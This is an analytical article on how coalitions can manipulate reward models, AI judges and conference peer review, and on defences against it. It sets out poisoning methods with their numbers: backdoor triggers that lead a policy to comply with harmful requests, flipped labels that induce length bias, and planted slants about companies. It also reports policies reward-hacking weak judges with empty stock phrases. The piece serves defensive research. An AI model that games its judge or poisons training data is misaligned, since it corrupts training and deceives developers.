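# Defending reward models and AI judges against coordinated manipulation

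## Reward models, AI judges and peer reviewers: what can be manipulated

Once a large language model can write fluent text, its developer collects judgments of its answers, such as which of two is better, and trains the model to produce more of what the judgments favor. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Paid people supplied the judgments at first, but language models now supply many of them. Anyone who can manipulate the judgments can influence the model trained on them, and a coalition, meaning several people or accounts acting on a common plan, can do so more than its members could separately.

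Scientific conferences have a similar problem. They select papers based on reviewers' judgments, and some reviewers have colluded with authors. Researchers have spent years designing defenses against this. Some of those defenses might carry over to AI training, but others probably won't. Telling which requires knowing how each system turns judgments into decisions.

### From preference labels to a trained model

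RLHF relies on preference labels, each of which records which of two answers to the same prompt a labeler, either a person or a model, judged better. Developers use many of these labels to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard design, in which engineers add a small final layer to a language model. That layer computes the score from the model's internal state at the end of the answer.

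A formula from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model, connects scores to labels. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a labeler prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The predicted probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that labelers choose A 73% of the time. Fitting a reward model reverses this calculation by adjusting the scores until the predicted probabilities match the known labels as closely as possible. Suppose 100 labelers compare A with B and 73 choose A. The best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1. If 20 of those 73 agree to switch to B, the count becomes 53 to 47 and the gap shrinks to 0.12. If 24 switch, B scores higher than A. Real datasets rarely have 100 labels for one pair, and a reward model generalizes from one pair to similar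 ones, so a false label also shifts the scores of answers that nobody labeled.

The reward model then takes the labelers' place. The policy, which is the model in training, writes answers to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal as maximizing

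$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The second term measures how far the policy $\pi$ has drifted from a frozen earlier copy of itself, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The penalty is there because a reward model is accurate only on the kind of answers it learned from. Under too much pressure the score keeps climbing while quality, measured some other way, peaks and then falls. Lambert calls this over-optimization and considers it unavoidable as long as the reward is itself a learned model.

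The main contribution of Rafailov and colleagues was to show that a developer can skip the separate reward model. The goal above has an exact solution, in which the best policy gives each answer its old probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled. Solving that for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers in a pair and cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one answer's reward from the other's. The remaining terms contain only the policy's own probabilities, so the developer can fit the policy directly to the labels, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO).

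DPO trains the model directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model that a defender could test. A reward model may also partly protect the finished model from false labels. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated malicious labelers who taught a reward model to favor harmful answers whenever a secret word appeared in the prompt. False labels on 0.5% of the data were enough to mislead the reward model, but about 5% were needed for the policy to learn the behavior.

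Neither method settles whose preferences should count. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that Bradley-Terry fitting can act as a hidden voting rule that gives labelers a reason to misreport their preferences when groups disagree, and that DPO inherits this problem.

### AI judges

Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, while one from a language model costs less than a cent. That difference explains much of the spread of AI judges, which the literature calls "LLM-as-a-judge". *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines such a judge as a function that takes as input the material to be judged and a context of instructions, criteria and examples. The judge may score one answer, compare two or rank many.

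In training, an AI judge can replace the labelers or the reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes using one as a labeler. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order, and the Chinese company DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear margin to train a reward model. In other cases, the judge's verdict is itself the reward, often through a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for the particular prompt. The judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

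Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but biased. AI labels seem more worrying for security, because random errors largely cancel over thousands of labels but a shared bias does not.

### Where manipulation can enter

A reward model or AI judge can be manipulated by poisoning, which corrupts the data it learns from, or by gaming, which leaves the judge unchanged and produces answers that score well without being better. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and describes gaming as training pressure that builds up on the bias. In these terms, a poisoner adds a bias of their choosing instead of exploiting one that is already there, as gaming does.

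The most direct way to manipulate a reward model is to corrupt its training labels. Developers often buy labels from vendors with large professional workforces, and Rando and Tramèr think it reasonable to assume that an adversary could control some fraction of so much data. The coalition would be a group of labelers, or one person using several names.

User votes are more exposed to manipulation because anyone can be a user. Chat applications sometimes let users pick the better of two answers or rate each reply with a thumbs up or down, and visitors to the public site Arena vote between two models. Some operators train on these votes, while others only use them to compare models. One actor can vote through many fake accounts, and a developer whose model is publicly ranked has a motive to vote for it or against a competitor's.

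Rando and Tramèr poisoned a dataset collected by the AI company Anthropic, in which the same person wrote the prompt and ranked the two answers. A malicious labeler could therefore both plant the secret word in the prompt and rank the harmful answer higher. Rando and Tramèr note that giving the two jobs to different people would make the data more robust.

A judge's training can bias its verdicts even without an attacker. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that judges from the GPT and Claude families gave higher scores to other models in their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. *Preference Leakage* (2025) tested judges on "student" models that had learned from text written by a related model. The average bias toward the student was 23.6% when the judge itself had written that text, 8.9% when another model in the same series had, and 2.8% when a model from a different series in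 the same family had. Part of such a gap can come from real differences in quality, which *Who Judges Matters* (2026) warns can be mistaken for bias. The GPT and Claude models in these comparisons are also old. Still, judges from one family may share a bias and skew a panel's result as if they had coordinated.

The answer being judged can also be manipulated. A person can plant text in it to steer the judge, but a policy can learn to exploit the judge during training without anyone planning it. In one training run described in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), the policy collapsed into writing short stock phrases that usually introduce a solution, with no solution after them, because the AI judge kept marking them correct. The policy happened to write such a phrase, the judge rewarded it, and training made it more frequent.

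Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, asked which flaw a policy will exploit first. They predicted this using exposure, which is how often the starting policy writes a given kind of junk answer multiplied by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. The policy came to exploit a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges. The flaw it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs but the highest acceptance rate in only 6, so auditing the judge alone would have identified the wrong flaw half the time. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where a junk answer is often the only one in its batch to earn a reward, so training reinforces it strongly. However, the researchers had planted the junk patterns in the policy beforehand by fine-tuning, and no exploitation appeared within 300 steps in control runs without planting.

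A stronger judge leaves less room for manipulation. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a policy against a weak AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, and had three stronger models check the rubric criteria that the judge had just begun to credit. During training, the share of these criteria that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a better training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow, so roughly a fifth of the newly earned credit was probably still undeserved.

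### How a conference assigns papers to reviewers

A large computer science conference has to assign all its submissions to reviewers at once. Reviewers first bid on papers to indicate how much they would like to review them. Software combines the bids with other evidence, such as each reviewer's past publications, into a similarity score for each reviewer-paper pair. It then finds the assignment with the highest total similarity, subject to a maximum load per reviewer and a fixed number of reviewers per paper, commonly three. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) lists NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, among the users of this method. Because reviewers supply the bids, one who knows the algorithm can bid to get a chosen paper, either to promote it under a deal with its author, as members of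 collusion rings do, or to get it rejected.

### Four differences that decide what transfers

A few reviewers decide whether a paper is accepted, while a reward model is trained on all the labels together. Jecmen and colleagues observe that when a paper has three reviewers, two dishonest ones can probably overrule the honest one, so colluders who get the assignment they want are close to succeeding. Two labelers among thousands cannot outvote the rest on ordinary answers. But where honest labels are scarce, as on prompts that contain a rare word, a small coalition can supply almost all of the labels, which is how half a percent of the data could mislead a reward model. Keeping a particular judge away from a particular item therefore protects a paper more than a reward model, since a false label can do harm whichever pair it is attached to.

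Peer reviewers usually have papers of their own at stake, so much of the theory of honest peer review relies on rules that stop a reviewer's verdicts from affecting the fate of his own paper. Such rules remove one strong reason to lie. They do not change the motives of a hired labeler who takes a bribe, pushes a political cause or clicks at random to save time, because labelers usually have no comparable stake. The rules fit better where a developer's staff vote on their own product, or where a model grades answers from its own family.

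A policy in training has far more chances to find a flaw than a colluding reviewer, who acts only a handful of times per conference. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model, trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. Lyu and colleagues found only 19 junk answers among the 174,760 that their policy wrote before any were planted. At that rate, a run as long as R1-Zero's would contain about 580, and in their experiments a flaw took hold after 234 to 804 rewarded answers. The comparison is loose, because the 580 would be spread over fourteen kinds of junk and no judge in the study accepted every kind, but it suggests that a flaw too rare to matter at a conference can matter in a long training run. DeepSeek graded R1-Zero by fixed rules instead of a learned reward model because it had seen learned reward models being gamed. For the later R1, it did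 use preference rewards, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, again because of the risk of gaming.

The last difference favors the defender, because a training operator has more control than a conference organizer. Organizers depend on reviewers' bids and expertise, and they see so few reviews from each person that, according to Jecmen and colleagues, statistics on individual behavior are too noisy to reveal much. A training operator can send any pair of answers to any labeler, repeat a pair, include hidden test items whose right answers it already knows, and retrain without one labeler's work. It can also log every answer and verdict. The operator has less control when a vendor manages the labelers, and less still with user votes, because people choose whether to vote and the operator may not know how many people control the accounts.

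## How reviewers and authors collude at scientific conferences

Authors have strong reasons to influence who reviews their papers. Large AI conferences accept only 15% to 25% of submissions, and some countries tie promotions and salaries to the number of papers a researcher publishes at certain conferences. Whether a paper is accepted also depends heavily on which reviewers it gets. In 2014 the organizers of NeurIPS had two independent committees review the same tenth of the submissions, and one committee rejected almost 60% of the papers that the other accepted. Michael Littman cited these facts in *Collusion Rings Threaten the Integrity of Computer Science Research* (2021) to explain why some authors had started to cheat.

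### A collusion ring, step by step

Littman, a computer scientist who had helped organize several large conferences, described a collusion ring at an AI conference he did not name. The evidence is not public. He relied on the program chairs, the conference's scientific organizers, who had spent many hours documenting the case.

The members submitted their papers and told each other the titles. Reviewers at these conferences do not see authors' names, so members needed the titles to find each other's papers among thousands. They then bid to review those papers, sometimes from duplicate accounts as well. They also hid their relationships, because conferences ask reviewers to declare conflicts of interest and do not assign them papers where they have one.

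A member assigned another member's paper wrote a very positive review. One such review might not be enough, because a paper's reviewers read each other's reviews and try to agree on a recommendation. Colluders may therefore have privately lobbied the area chair, a senior reviewer who oversees the paper's reviews. When they discovered the name of an honest reviewer who seemed open to influence, they occasionally sent that person threatening emails. Some changed their displayed names during the discussion, perhaps to avoid a reputation for supporting weak papers. Senior researchers had trapped some members into colluding, and Littman hoped to encourage those members to get out.

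The ring depended on bids, which assignment software follows closely. At AAAI 2021, another large AI conference, reviewers had bid positively on 77.4% of the papers assigned to them, according to *Tradeoffs in Preventing Manipulation in Paper Bidding for Reviewer Assignment* (2022).

The duplicate accounts turned out to be a larger problem than Littman's brief mention suggests. OpenReview, a nonprofit platform that runs peer review for most leading AI conferences, investigated several of these conferences in 2024 and 2025. Shah, Bok and colleagues (2025) report in *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* that OpenReview's staff found 94 reviewer profiles with fake identities. The cheat signs up with a real researcher's name and publication record but gives an email address the cheat controls. The cheat then tries to get assigned to review their own paper and, if successful, praises it.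 One person can do this alone, though some cheats created several profiles to improve their chances, and others teamed up.

All 94 profiles had passed an email check, in which the owner of the address clicks a link to confirm it. Ninety-two of the addresses belonged to reputable universities and two to defunct institutions. Many universities let members and visitors create extra addresses, so someone with access to one account could add an address resembling a colleague's name. Many conferences also copy their reviewer lists from year to year, so an undetected impostor can keep being invited back. Shah and colleagues recommend checking that a reviewer's past papers came through the same account or email address as the reviews. A company that hires labelers could check their work history in a similar way, but a website that collects votes from the public usually has no such history.

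### Reviewers who want a paper rejected

Some reviewers seek out a paper to get it rejected, which Jecmen and colleagues call torpedo reviewing. The paper may compete with the reviewer's own work, or the reviewer may dislike the whole approach. Jecmen and colleagues quote a warning that if two or three reviewers out of hundreds object to a line of research, they can bid on every paper in it, write terrible reviews and block publication indefinitely.

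*Decision by Vetocracy*, a post on the machine learning blog hunch.net, describes a suspected case of manipulation from an author's perspective. A reviewer had dismissed a paper's central idea as vacuous. The authors pointed explicitly to a mathematical result that answered the objection, but they received the same review a third time, with no response to the result. They concluded that someone was bidding to review the paper in order to reject it. This is an inference, since a careless reviewer with a fixed opinion might have done the same. Anonymous submission did not help, because the authors had discussed the problem and their methods openly and the paper had only one plausible source.

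A torpedo reviewer needs no accomplice and receives no favor in return, so investigators have no exchange to look for. The attack also takes fewer people than getting a weak paper accepted, which often requires more than one glowing review. At a conference that rejects most submissions, one very negative review may be enough to get a borderline paper rejected.

### Getting the right paper without bidding

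Some organizers responded to bid manipulation by abolishing bids, including those of the computer vision conference CVPR and of ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for language technology conferences. They rely more on text matching, in which software compares a submission with each reviewer's past papers. Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah (2024) showed in *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions* that colluders can manipulate this comparison, which many organizers and researchers had assumed was impossible.

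The attack targets SPECTER, a widely used model that turns a paper's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers. Papers on related subjects get similar lists, and the software measures the similarity of two papers by the cosine of the angle between their lists. It compares the submission with each paper in a reviewer's profile, typically the ten most recent, and combines the results into one score. If $c_1, \dots, c_n$ are the similarities to the reviewer's $n$ papers, the two common scores are

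$$s_{\max} = \max(c_1,\dots,c_n) \qquad\text{and}\qquad s_{\text{mean}} = \frac{c_1 + \dots + c_n}{n}$$

Many conferences let reviewers choose which papers appear in their profile, so the colluding reviewer first deletes all but the one most similar to the ally's submission. If one of the reviewer's ten papers has a similarity of 0.9 and the other nine have 0.5, the deletions raise the average from 0.54 to 0.9.

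The author then edits the abstract to bring it closer to that one remaining paper. One edit adds a background sentence on the reviewer's subject. In one example, an abstract about connecting language models to images gained a sentence about robots finding objects in unfamiliar rooms. Together with the trimmed profile, this moved the reviewer from 101st place to first. The other edit inserts words that SPECTER responds to, often using them in a different sense. For example, "manifold" is a technical term in geometry, but an author can also write that the importance of privacy "has increased manifold."

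Hsieh and colleagues simulated the attack with 3,218 papers and 7,900 reviewers from NeurIPS 2023. They mostly chose pairs in which the reviewer ranked 101st for the paper, because such a reviewer would almost never be assigned it: OpenReview sets the similarity to zero for anyone below the top 100. They counted the attack as a success if the reviewer reached the top five, since most papers have three to six reviewers. A version of GPT-4 from early 2024 wrote the edits.

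| Original rank | Attack | Reached first place | Reached top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Trimmed profile only | 18% | 42% |
| 101 | Trimmed profile, automatic edits | 66% | 88% |
| 101 | Trimmed profile, edits supervised by a person | 76% | 92% |
| 501 | Trimmed profile, automatic edits | 60% | 83% |
| 1,001 | Trimmed profile, automatic edits | 48% | 67% |

The supervised version covered only 25 pairs, so its advantage over the automatic one is uncertain. The last row is more striking, because a reviewer in 1,001st place usually works on something else. Colluders could plan the attack without the current reviewer list, because conferences publish past lists, and a reviewer's rank after the attack on the 2022 list correlated strongly with the rank on the 2023 list (0.85 or higher). But a high rank does not guarantee an assignment, and the simulation left out reviewers' maximum loads and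 declared conflicts of interest.

To test whether honest reviewers would notice manipulated abstracts, Hsieh and colleagues had 58 researchers write 116 short reviews without telling them the purpose. The reviewers judged 24% of the manipulated abstracts inconsistent with the paper, compared with 6% of abstracts that a language model had only paraphrased, but none of them suspected manipulation. The traces of the edits look like bad writing, which gives colluders an excuse if someone confronts them.

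Hsieh and colleagues tested two fixes. The first was to average the similarities instead of taking the maximum. When reviewers could not change their profiles, automatic edits reached the top five 49% of the time with the maximum and 32% with the average. Averaging alone does not help if the reviewer can cut the profile down to one paper, because the average and the maximum are then the same. The second fix was therefore to require a larger profile. *Vulnerability of Automated Text Matching–Based Reviewer Assignments to Collusions*, a short report on the same work, reports that the attack succeeded only 19% of the time when reviewers had to list ten papers.

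Both fixes make honest assignments somewhat worse. A reviewer who has changed fields has good reason to remove old papers, and using the maximum similarity seems to find better-qualified reviewers than using the average. Hsieh and colleagues suggest the 75th percentile as a compromise. These fixes weaken the attack but don't stop it, because even a 19% success rate is high for a reviewer who would otherwise have almost no chance. An AI developer can avoid the problem on ordinary questions by not letting labelers' profiles affect who judges what, but it would return if the developer used similar software to send medical or legal questions to specialists.

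### What happened when reviewers lost their anonymity

Conferences normally hide reviewers' names from authors, partly to protect reviewers from pressure. In November 2025 these names leaked at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. *ICLR 2026 Response to Security Incident* (ICLR, 2025) reports that someone exploited a bug in OpenReview to collect the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for over ten thousand papers, or 45% of the conference. OpenReview fixed the bug about an hour after ICLR learned of it on November 27, but the names were already circulating online. The next morning the organizers found that someone had posted comments on 600 papers naming their reviewers.

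Attempts at collusion between authors and reviewers followed immediately. People who were neither authors nor reviewers harassed and intimidated several reviewers and offered them bribes. The organizers also heard that someone might have been using the bug since November 11, in which case reviewers could have come under pressure at any time during the discussion period.

The organizers considered starting again with new reviewers but decided that the extra work would be unreasonable. They froze the discussion, restored all reviews and scores to what they were before it began, and gave every paper a new area chair whose name the attackers did not know. *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* (ICLR, 2026) explains that they chose that point because the bug had entered the software when the discussion period started. The reset also erased honest changes of mind, so the new area chairs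 had to work out from the record how each discussion would probably have ended. ICLR banned members of its own community who had taken part in collusion, threats or harassment, and rejected their papers. Many of the cases involved people outside that community, who presumably had less to lose from a ban.

The same bug did little damage at ACL Rolling Review (ARR). *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) says that nearly all ARR reviews were final by then, so pressure could have changed only a few late ones. The organizers replaced the senior reviewers on nine papers as a precaution.

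Anonymity protects honest reviewers, since they came under pressure as soon as their names were public. It offers little protection against a collusion ring, whose members tell each other which papers are theirs. A leak can also expose thousands of people at once, and their names can't be made secret again. ICLR could recover because it had stored reviews from before the leak and could bring in decision makers the attackers had not identified. An AI developer can copy both precautions cheaply by storing every version of a label with its date and keeping some trusted labelers in reserve. Labels are also less exposed than reviews if labelers submit them once and never discuss them.

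### How strangers can sustain a deal

Littman's colluders apparently knew each other. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) describes reviewers who look for partners among strangers on WhatsApp, Telegram and X. A typical post names a conference and a subject and proposes that two people bid on each other's papers and give them high scores. The paper paraphrases three such threads without names, so readers cannot check them or tell how common they are. Partners who meet this way have no shared employer or joint papers, so a conflict-of-interest check will not stop them from reviewing each other's work.

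Strangers also have little reason to trust each other. One of them has to reveal a paper first, and the other may report it to the organizers. Neither can see whether the other really bid. The final step, after each has received the other's paper, is the most difficult. Writing a dishonest review takes extra effort, $c_e$, because the review has to convince the other reviewers and the area chair. It also carries a probability $d$ of getting caught and incurring a penalty $\pi$. The writer gets nothing in return, because the favorable review of the writer's own paper depends on the partner. An honest review therefore leaves the writer better off by $d\pi + c_e$, whatever the partner does.

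If the partners deal only once, reasoning backward from the last step shows that the arrangement fails. Each expects an honest review from the other, so bidding on the other's paper wastes a bid. If nobody will bid, revealing a paper brings only risk, and posting the offer is pointless. This holds however valuable a favorable review is, so making publication more valuable would not make the deal work. Yet people do post such offers, and Xing and Brian conclude that something outside the single exchange must be enforcing the deals.

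They point to three features of academic life that help colluders enforce their deals. Authors see the reviews of their own papers, so they know whether a partner kept the deal. Major conferences have deadlines every two or three months, so the same two people can trade favors again. Recruitment groups last from one deadline to the next, so members can warn others about someone who broke a deal.

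The effect of repetition can be calculated. Let $b$ be the value of one favorable review, $\rho$ the probability that a bid leads to the assignment, and $c_b$ the cost of using up a bid. In each round, a partner who keeps the deal expects to gain $g$ and to pay $w$, where

$$g = \rho b \qquad\text{and}\qquad w = \rho(d\pi + c_e) + c_b$$

Let $\delta$ be the weight a partner gives to the next round, which combines impatience with the chance that the partnership survives until then. Keeping the deal forever is worth $(g-w)/(1-\delta)$. A cheat takes the partner's favor once, pays nothing and then loses the partner, which is worth $g$. Keeping the deal is at least as good when

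$$\frac{g-w}{1-\delta} \ge g, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad \delta g \ge w$$

Dividing by $g$ gives the lowest value of $\delta$ at which the deal holds:

$$\delta^* = \frac{w}{g} = \frac{d\pi + c_e}{b} + \frac{c_b}{\rho b}$$

For example, let a favorable review be worth 100 points, a penalty cost 500 and a bid cost 2. These proportions are Xing and Brian's default assumptions, and in their simulation a simple bid led to the assignment 31% of the time. Suppose also that organizers catch 10% of dishonest reviews, for an expected penalty of 50, and that writing one by hand costs 40 points of effort. Then

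$$\delta^* = \frac{50 + 40}{100} + \frac{2}{0.31 \times 100} \approx 0.96$$

Xing and Brian assume an actual $\delta$ of 0.85, so this deal would fail, because keeping it would be worth about 7 points while cheating once would bring 31. If a language model writes the review and the effort falls to 8 points, $\delta^*$ drops to about 0.64 and the deal holds, because keeping it is now worth about 74 points and cheating still brings 31. Organizers could break the deal by catching about 8% of dishonest reviews when reviewers write them by hand, but they would need to catch about 14% when a language model writes them.

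The formula assumes that someone who cheats on a deal always loses their partner. That is reasonable for reviews, which authors see, but less so for bids, because a partner who never bid looks the same as one who bid without success. Assigning papers partly at random makes the two even harder to tell apart. People may also keep promises to strangers for reasons the model leaves out, such as a sense of obligation, so recruitment posts do not prove that repetition sustains the deals.

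Repetition also explains why someone would reveal a paper's identity to a stranger. If a lasting partnership is worth $W$ and being reported to the organizers would mean a loss of $L$, revealing the paper is worthwhile when the chance that the stranger is a genuine colluder is at least $L/(W+L)$. At Xing and Brian's default values, that threshold is 57%, so revealing the paper can be rational even with a 43% chance of being reported. Harsher penalties increase $L$ and so raise the threshold, but each further increase of the same size raises it by less.

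Labelers could carry out such a deal with less effort than reviewers, even without a language model, because a false preference label takes one click and no explanation. But labelers usually have no paper of their own to trade, and if they cannot see each other's labels, they cannot tell whether a partner kept the deal. Strangers would probably struggle to organize a swap under those conditions. One person with many fake accounts would not need to trust anyone, and someone who pays labelers could offer money instead of a favor.

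### Simulated effects on conferences

Nobody has measured how much damage these deals do, because conferences do not release their bids or assignment records. All of Xing and Brian's figures for the spread and harm of collusion come from simulations. They matched the numbers of papers and reviewers, the scores and the acceptance rate to public data. They had no data on the value of a favorable review, the size of penalties or the likelihood that a stranger is genuine. For these, they assumed values or tried a range.

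In one simulation, 20,000 agents who differed in how much they valued publication and future payoffs decided whether to collude. When writing a dishonest review took effort equal to 40% of the value of a favorable one, as Xing and Brian assume for handwritten text, 68.2% of the agents could sustain collusion. The share rose to 91.9% when a language model cut the effort to 8%, and to 95.2% when the paper's own authors drafted the review and the reviewer's effort fell to zero. The upward trend is more reliable than the exact numbers, because the share for handwritten reviews ranged from 52% to 87% depending on how much agents differed in the value they put on a favorable review. The simulated agents also choose purely by expected payoff, so these percentages are not estimates of how many real reviewers would cheat.

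Another simulation modeled a conference with 6,000 papers, 9,000 reviewers and an acceptance rate of 25%. A colluding pair raised the chance of acceptance for each partner's paper from 25.0% to 28.2%. The gain was small because reviewers often aren't assigned the papers they bid on, and each paper has two other reviewers. Groups of four gained the most, 4.8 percentage points. Larger groups gained less because their members competed for the same places as reviewers.

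In a simulation, colluders gained more control over assignments by combining bids with the text manipulation that Hsieh and colleagues had demonstrated. A simple bid raised a reviewer's chance of receiving an ally's paper from 0.3% to 31%, and adding text manipulation raised it to 86%. The simulation assumed a fixed increase in similarity instead of testing edits to real abstracts.

When 5% of reviewers colluded and disguised their bids, they displaced 70 honest papers from the roughly 1,500 that the conference accepted. With 10% colluding, the number rose to 129. In the 5% case, the average quality of accepted papers fell by only 0.002 on a scale where a typical difference between papers is 1. Collusion mostly changed the outcome for papers near the acceptance line, so each displaced paper was almost as good as the one that replaced it. Nearly all of the harm therefore fell on the researchers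 whose papers were displaced.

Organizers can therefore miss collusion if they look only at averages. After the leak, ICLR found that acceptance decisions matched reviewers' opinions about as closely as in earlier years, and took this as a sign that its response had worked. The simulation suggests that such a comparison could look normal even if colluders had decided dozens of cases. A developer who tests a reward model only on average accuracy runs a similar risk, because attackers can concentrate false labels on a few kinds of prompts.

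## Poisoning a reward model through its preference labels

A coalition of labelers must use different tactics depending on how much of a model's behavior it wants to change. The broadest aim is a general bias, such as one toward longer answers, that appears whatever the user asks. A narrower aim is a slant on one subject, such as praise for a particular company. A backdoor is narrower still. The model behaves normally until a prompt contains a secret trigger, often a particular word or phrase, and then changes its behavior, for example by complying with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

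Coalitions also differ in what they control. Many labelers can only choose between two answers that someone else supplies. A labeler who also writes the prompts can plant a trigger, and someone who contributes to a public dataset can add whole pairs of answers written for the attack. Many of the most alarming results assume an attacker with one of these stronger forms of control.

### Why a few labels can reverse a rare subject

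Suppose a dataset contains $n$ honest labels on some subject, and a share $p$ of them favors the better kind of answer. A coalition flips $k$ of those favorable labels. If the reward model could fit this subject separately, the Bradley-Terry formula would give the better kind of answer a lead of

$$r_{\text{better}} - r_{\text{worse}} = \ln \frac{pn - k}{(1-p)n + k}$$

The lead turns negative once $k$ exceeds $(p - \tfrac{1}{2})n$. With $p$ at 73%, the coalition has to flip just over 23% of the labels on the subject. If 200 of a dataset's 100,000 labels concern that subject, 47 flips are enough. To reverse a preference that all 100,000 labels concern, the coalition would have to flip more than 23,000.

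An ordinary accuracy test would miss the 47 flips. The reward model's agreement with honest labels on the subject fell from 73% to 27%, but the subject makes up only 0.2% of the test, so overall accuracy falls by about 0.09 percentage points. On a test set of 2,200 pairs, chance alone moves the result by about one point.

The coalition needs to label the right pairs. If the developer assigns pairs at random, a coalition that does 5% of the work will see about 10 of the 200, which is far too few. Members who can write prompts or add pairs avoid this limit. A trigger word gives the coalition even more control, because its members supply every label on prompts that contain the word.

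Even then, the attack takes more than one false label, because the reward model applies what it has learned from ordinary prompts to prompts with the trigger. The false labels have to teach it that the trigger reverses which answer is better. It can't just learn that the trigger is good, since anything that raises both answers' scores equally cancels out of the formula.

### From a damaged reward model to a damaged policy

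Rando and Tramèr measured how many more. They trained reward models based on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA-2, using 42,537 pairs of answers in which labelers had picked the less harmful one. They added the trigger to the prompt and flipped the label in a random subset of the pairs. The table shows how often the smaller reward model still scored the safer answer higher.

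| Share of pairs poisoned | Accuracy on ordinary prompts | Accuracy on prompts with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% (212 pairs) | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

Accuracy on ordinary prompts never fell, so a standard test would not have detected the poisoning. The results were similar for the larger model, and triggers as short as a single character also worked.

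The table partly explains why 0.5% poisoning misled the reward model but corrupting the policy took roughly 5%. At 0.5%, the reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 57.5% of triggered pairs, which is close to chance. A policy can learn little from scores this erratic. At 5%, the reward model scored the harmful answer higher in about 72% of pairs, and by wider margins.

The rest of the gap probably comes from how the policy learns. An attacker who controls labels does not control the policy's outputs, and a reward model can only reinforce a harmful answer that the policy has produced. The trigger also has to appear in the prompts used to train the policy. Rando and Tramèr assumed that the developer would reuse the labelers' prompts for this training, so a larger poisoned share also meant that the policy trained on more prompts containing the trigger. A developer who used fresh prompts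 would remove that exposure.

With 3% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded when the policy trained for two passes over the prompts instead of one, though the effect was weaker than with 5%. It also succeeded when the poisoned prompts all concerned murder, but then it spread little to other harmful topics.

When an attack succeeded, reinforcement learning also extended the backdoor to new prompts and topics. This did not happen when Rando and Tramèr used supervised fine-tuning, which trained models only to imitate the preferred answers in the same poisoned data.

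### Biases and slants

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, objected that labelers usually can't insert trigger words and can only change rankings. They tested whether flipped rankings alone could make a model give longer answers, a goal they chose because AI companies commonly charge by length. They flipped 5% of the labels (about 16,500) in a safety dataset of about 330,000 pairs and trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

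Flipping labels selected with the help of a clean reward model produced a policy that wrote a longer answer than an unpoisoned one on 73.1% of prompts. Random flips among pairs where the shorter answer had won produced a longer answer on 57.1%. The selected flips raised average length from 63 to 86 tokens (words or parts of words) and lowered the reward model's accuracy on safety only from 69.9% to 69.0%, but the share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9%. The attack also needed thousands of labels, and a developer who tracks answer length would notice the 36% increase.

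A slant on one subject is harder to spot. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model mention one of six subjects, including Coca Cola, Pfizer and refugees, either positively or negatively. They added poisoned pairs equal to 1% of one dataset (3,500 pairs) and 4.6% of another (2,000 pairs). In an average of 80% to 95% of comparisons, depending on the dataset and type of opinion, the reward models then scored an answer with the planted opinion above the answer people had originally preferred. Their accuracy on clean pairs stayed the same.

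To train the policy, Baumgärtner and colleagues had it write 32 answers to each prompt, trained it to imitate the answer the reward model scored highest, and repeated this twice. They counted an attack as successful if the share of top-ranked answers containing planted mentions kept increasing and reached at least 10%. The attack succeeded for 18 of 24 combinations of name, opinion and dataset. Planted praise sometimes appeared in at least 95% of answers, even when the question had nothing to do with the name, which a user would notice quickly. Negative opinions were harder to plant, and in five cases they stayed at 3% or below.

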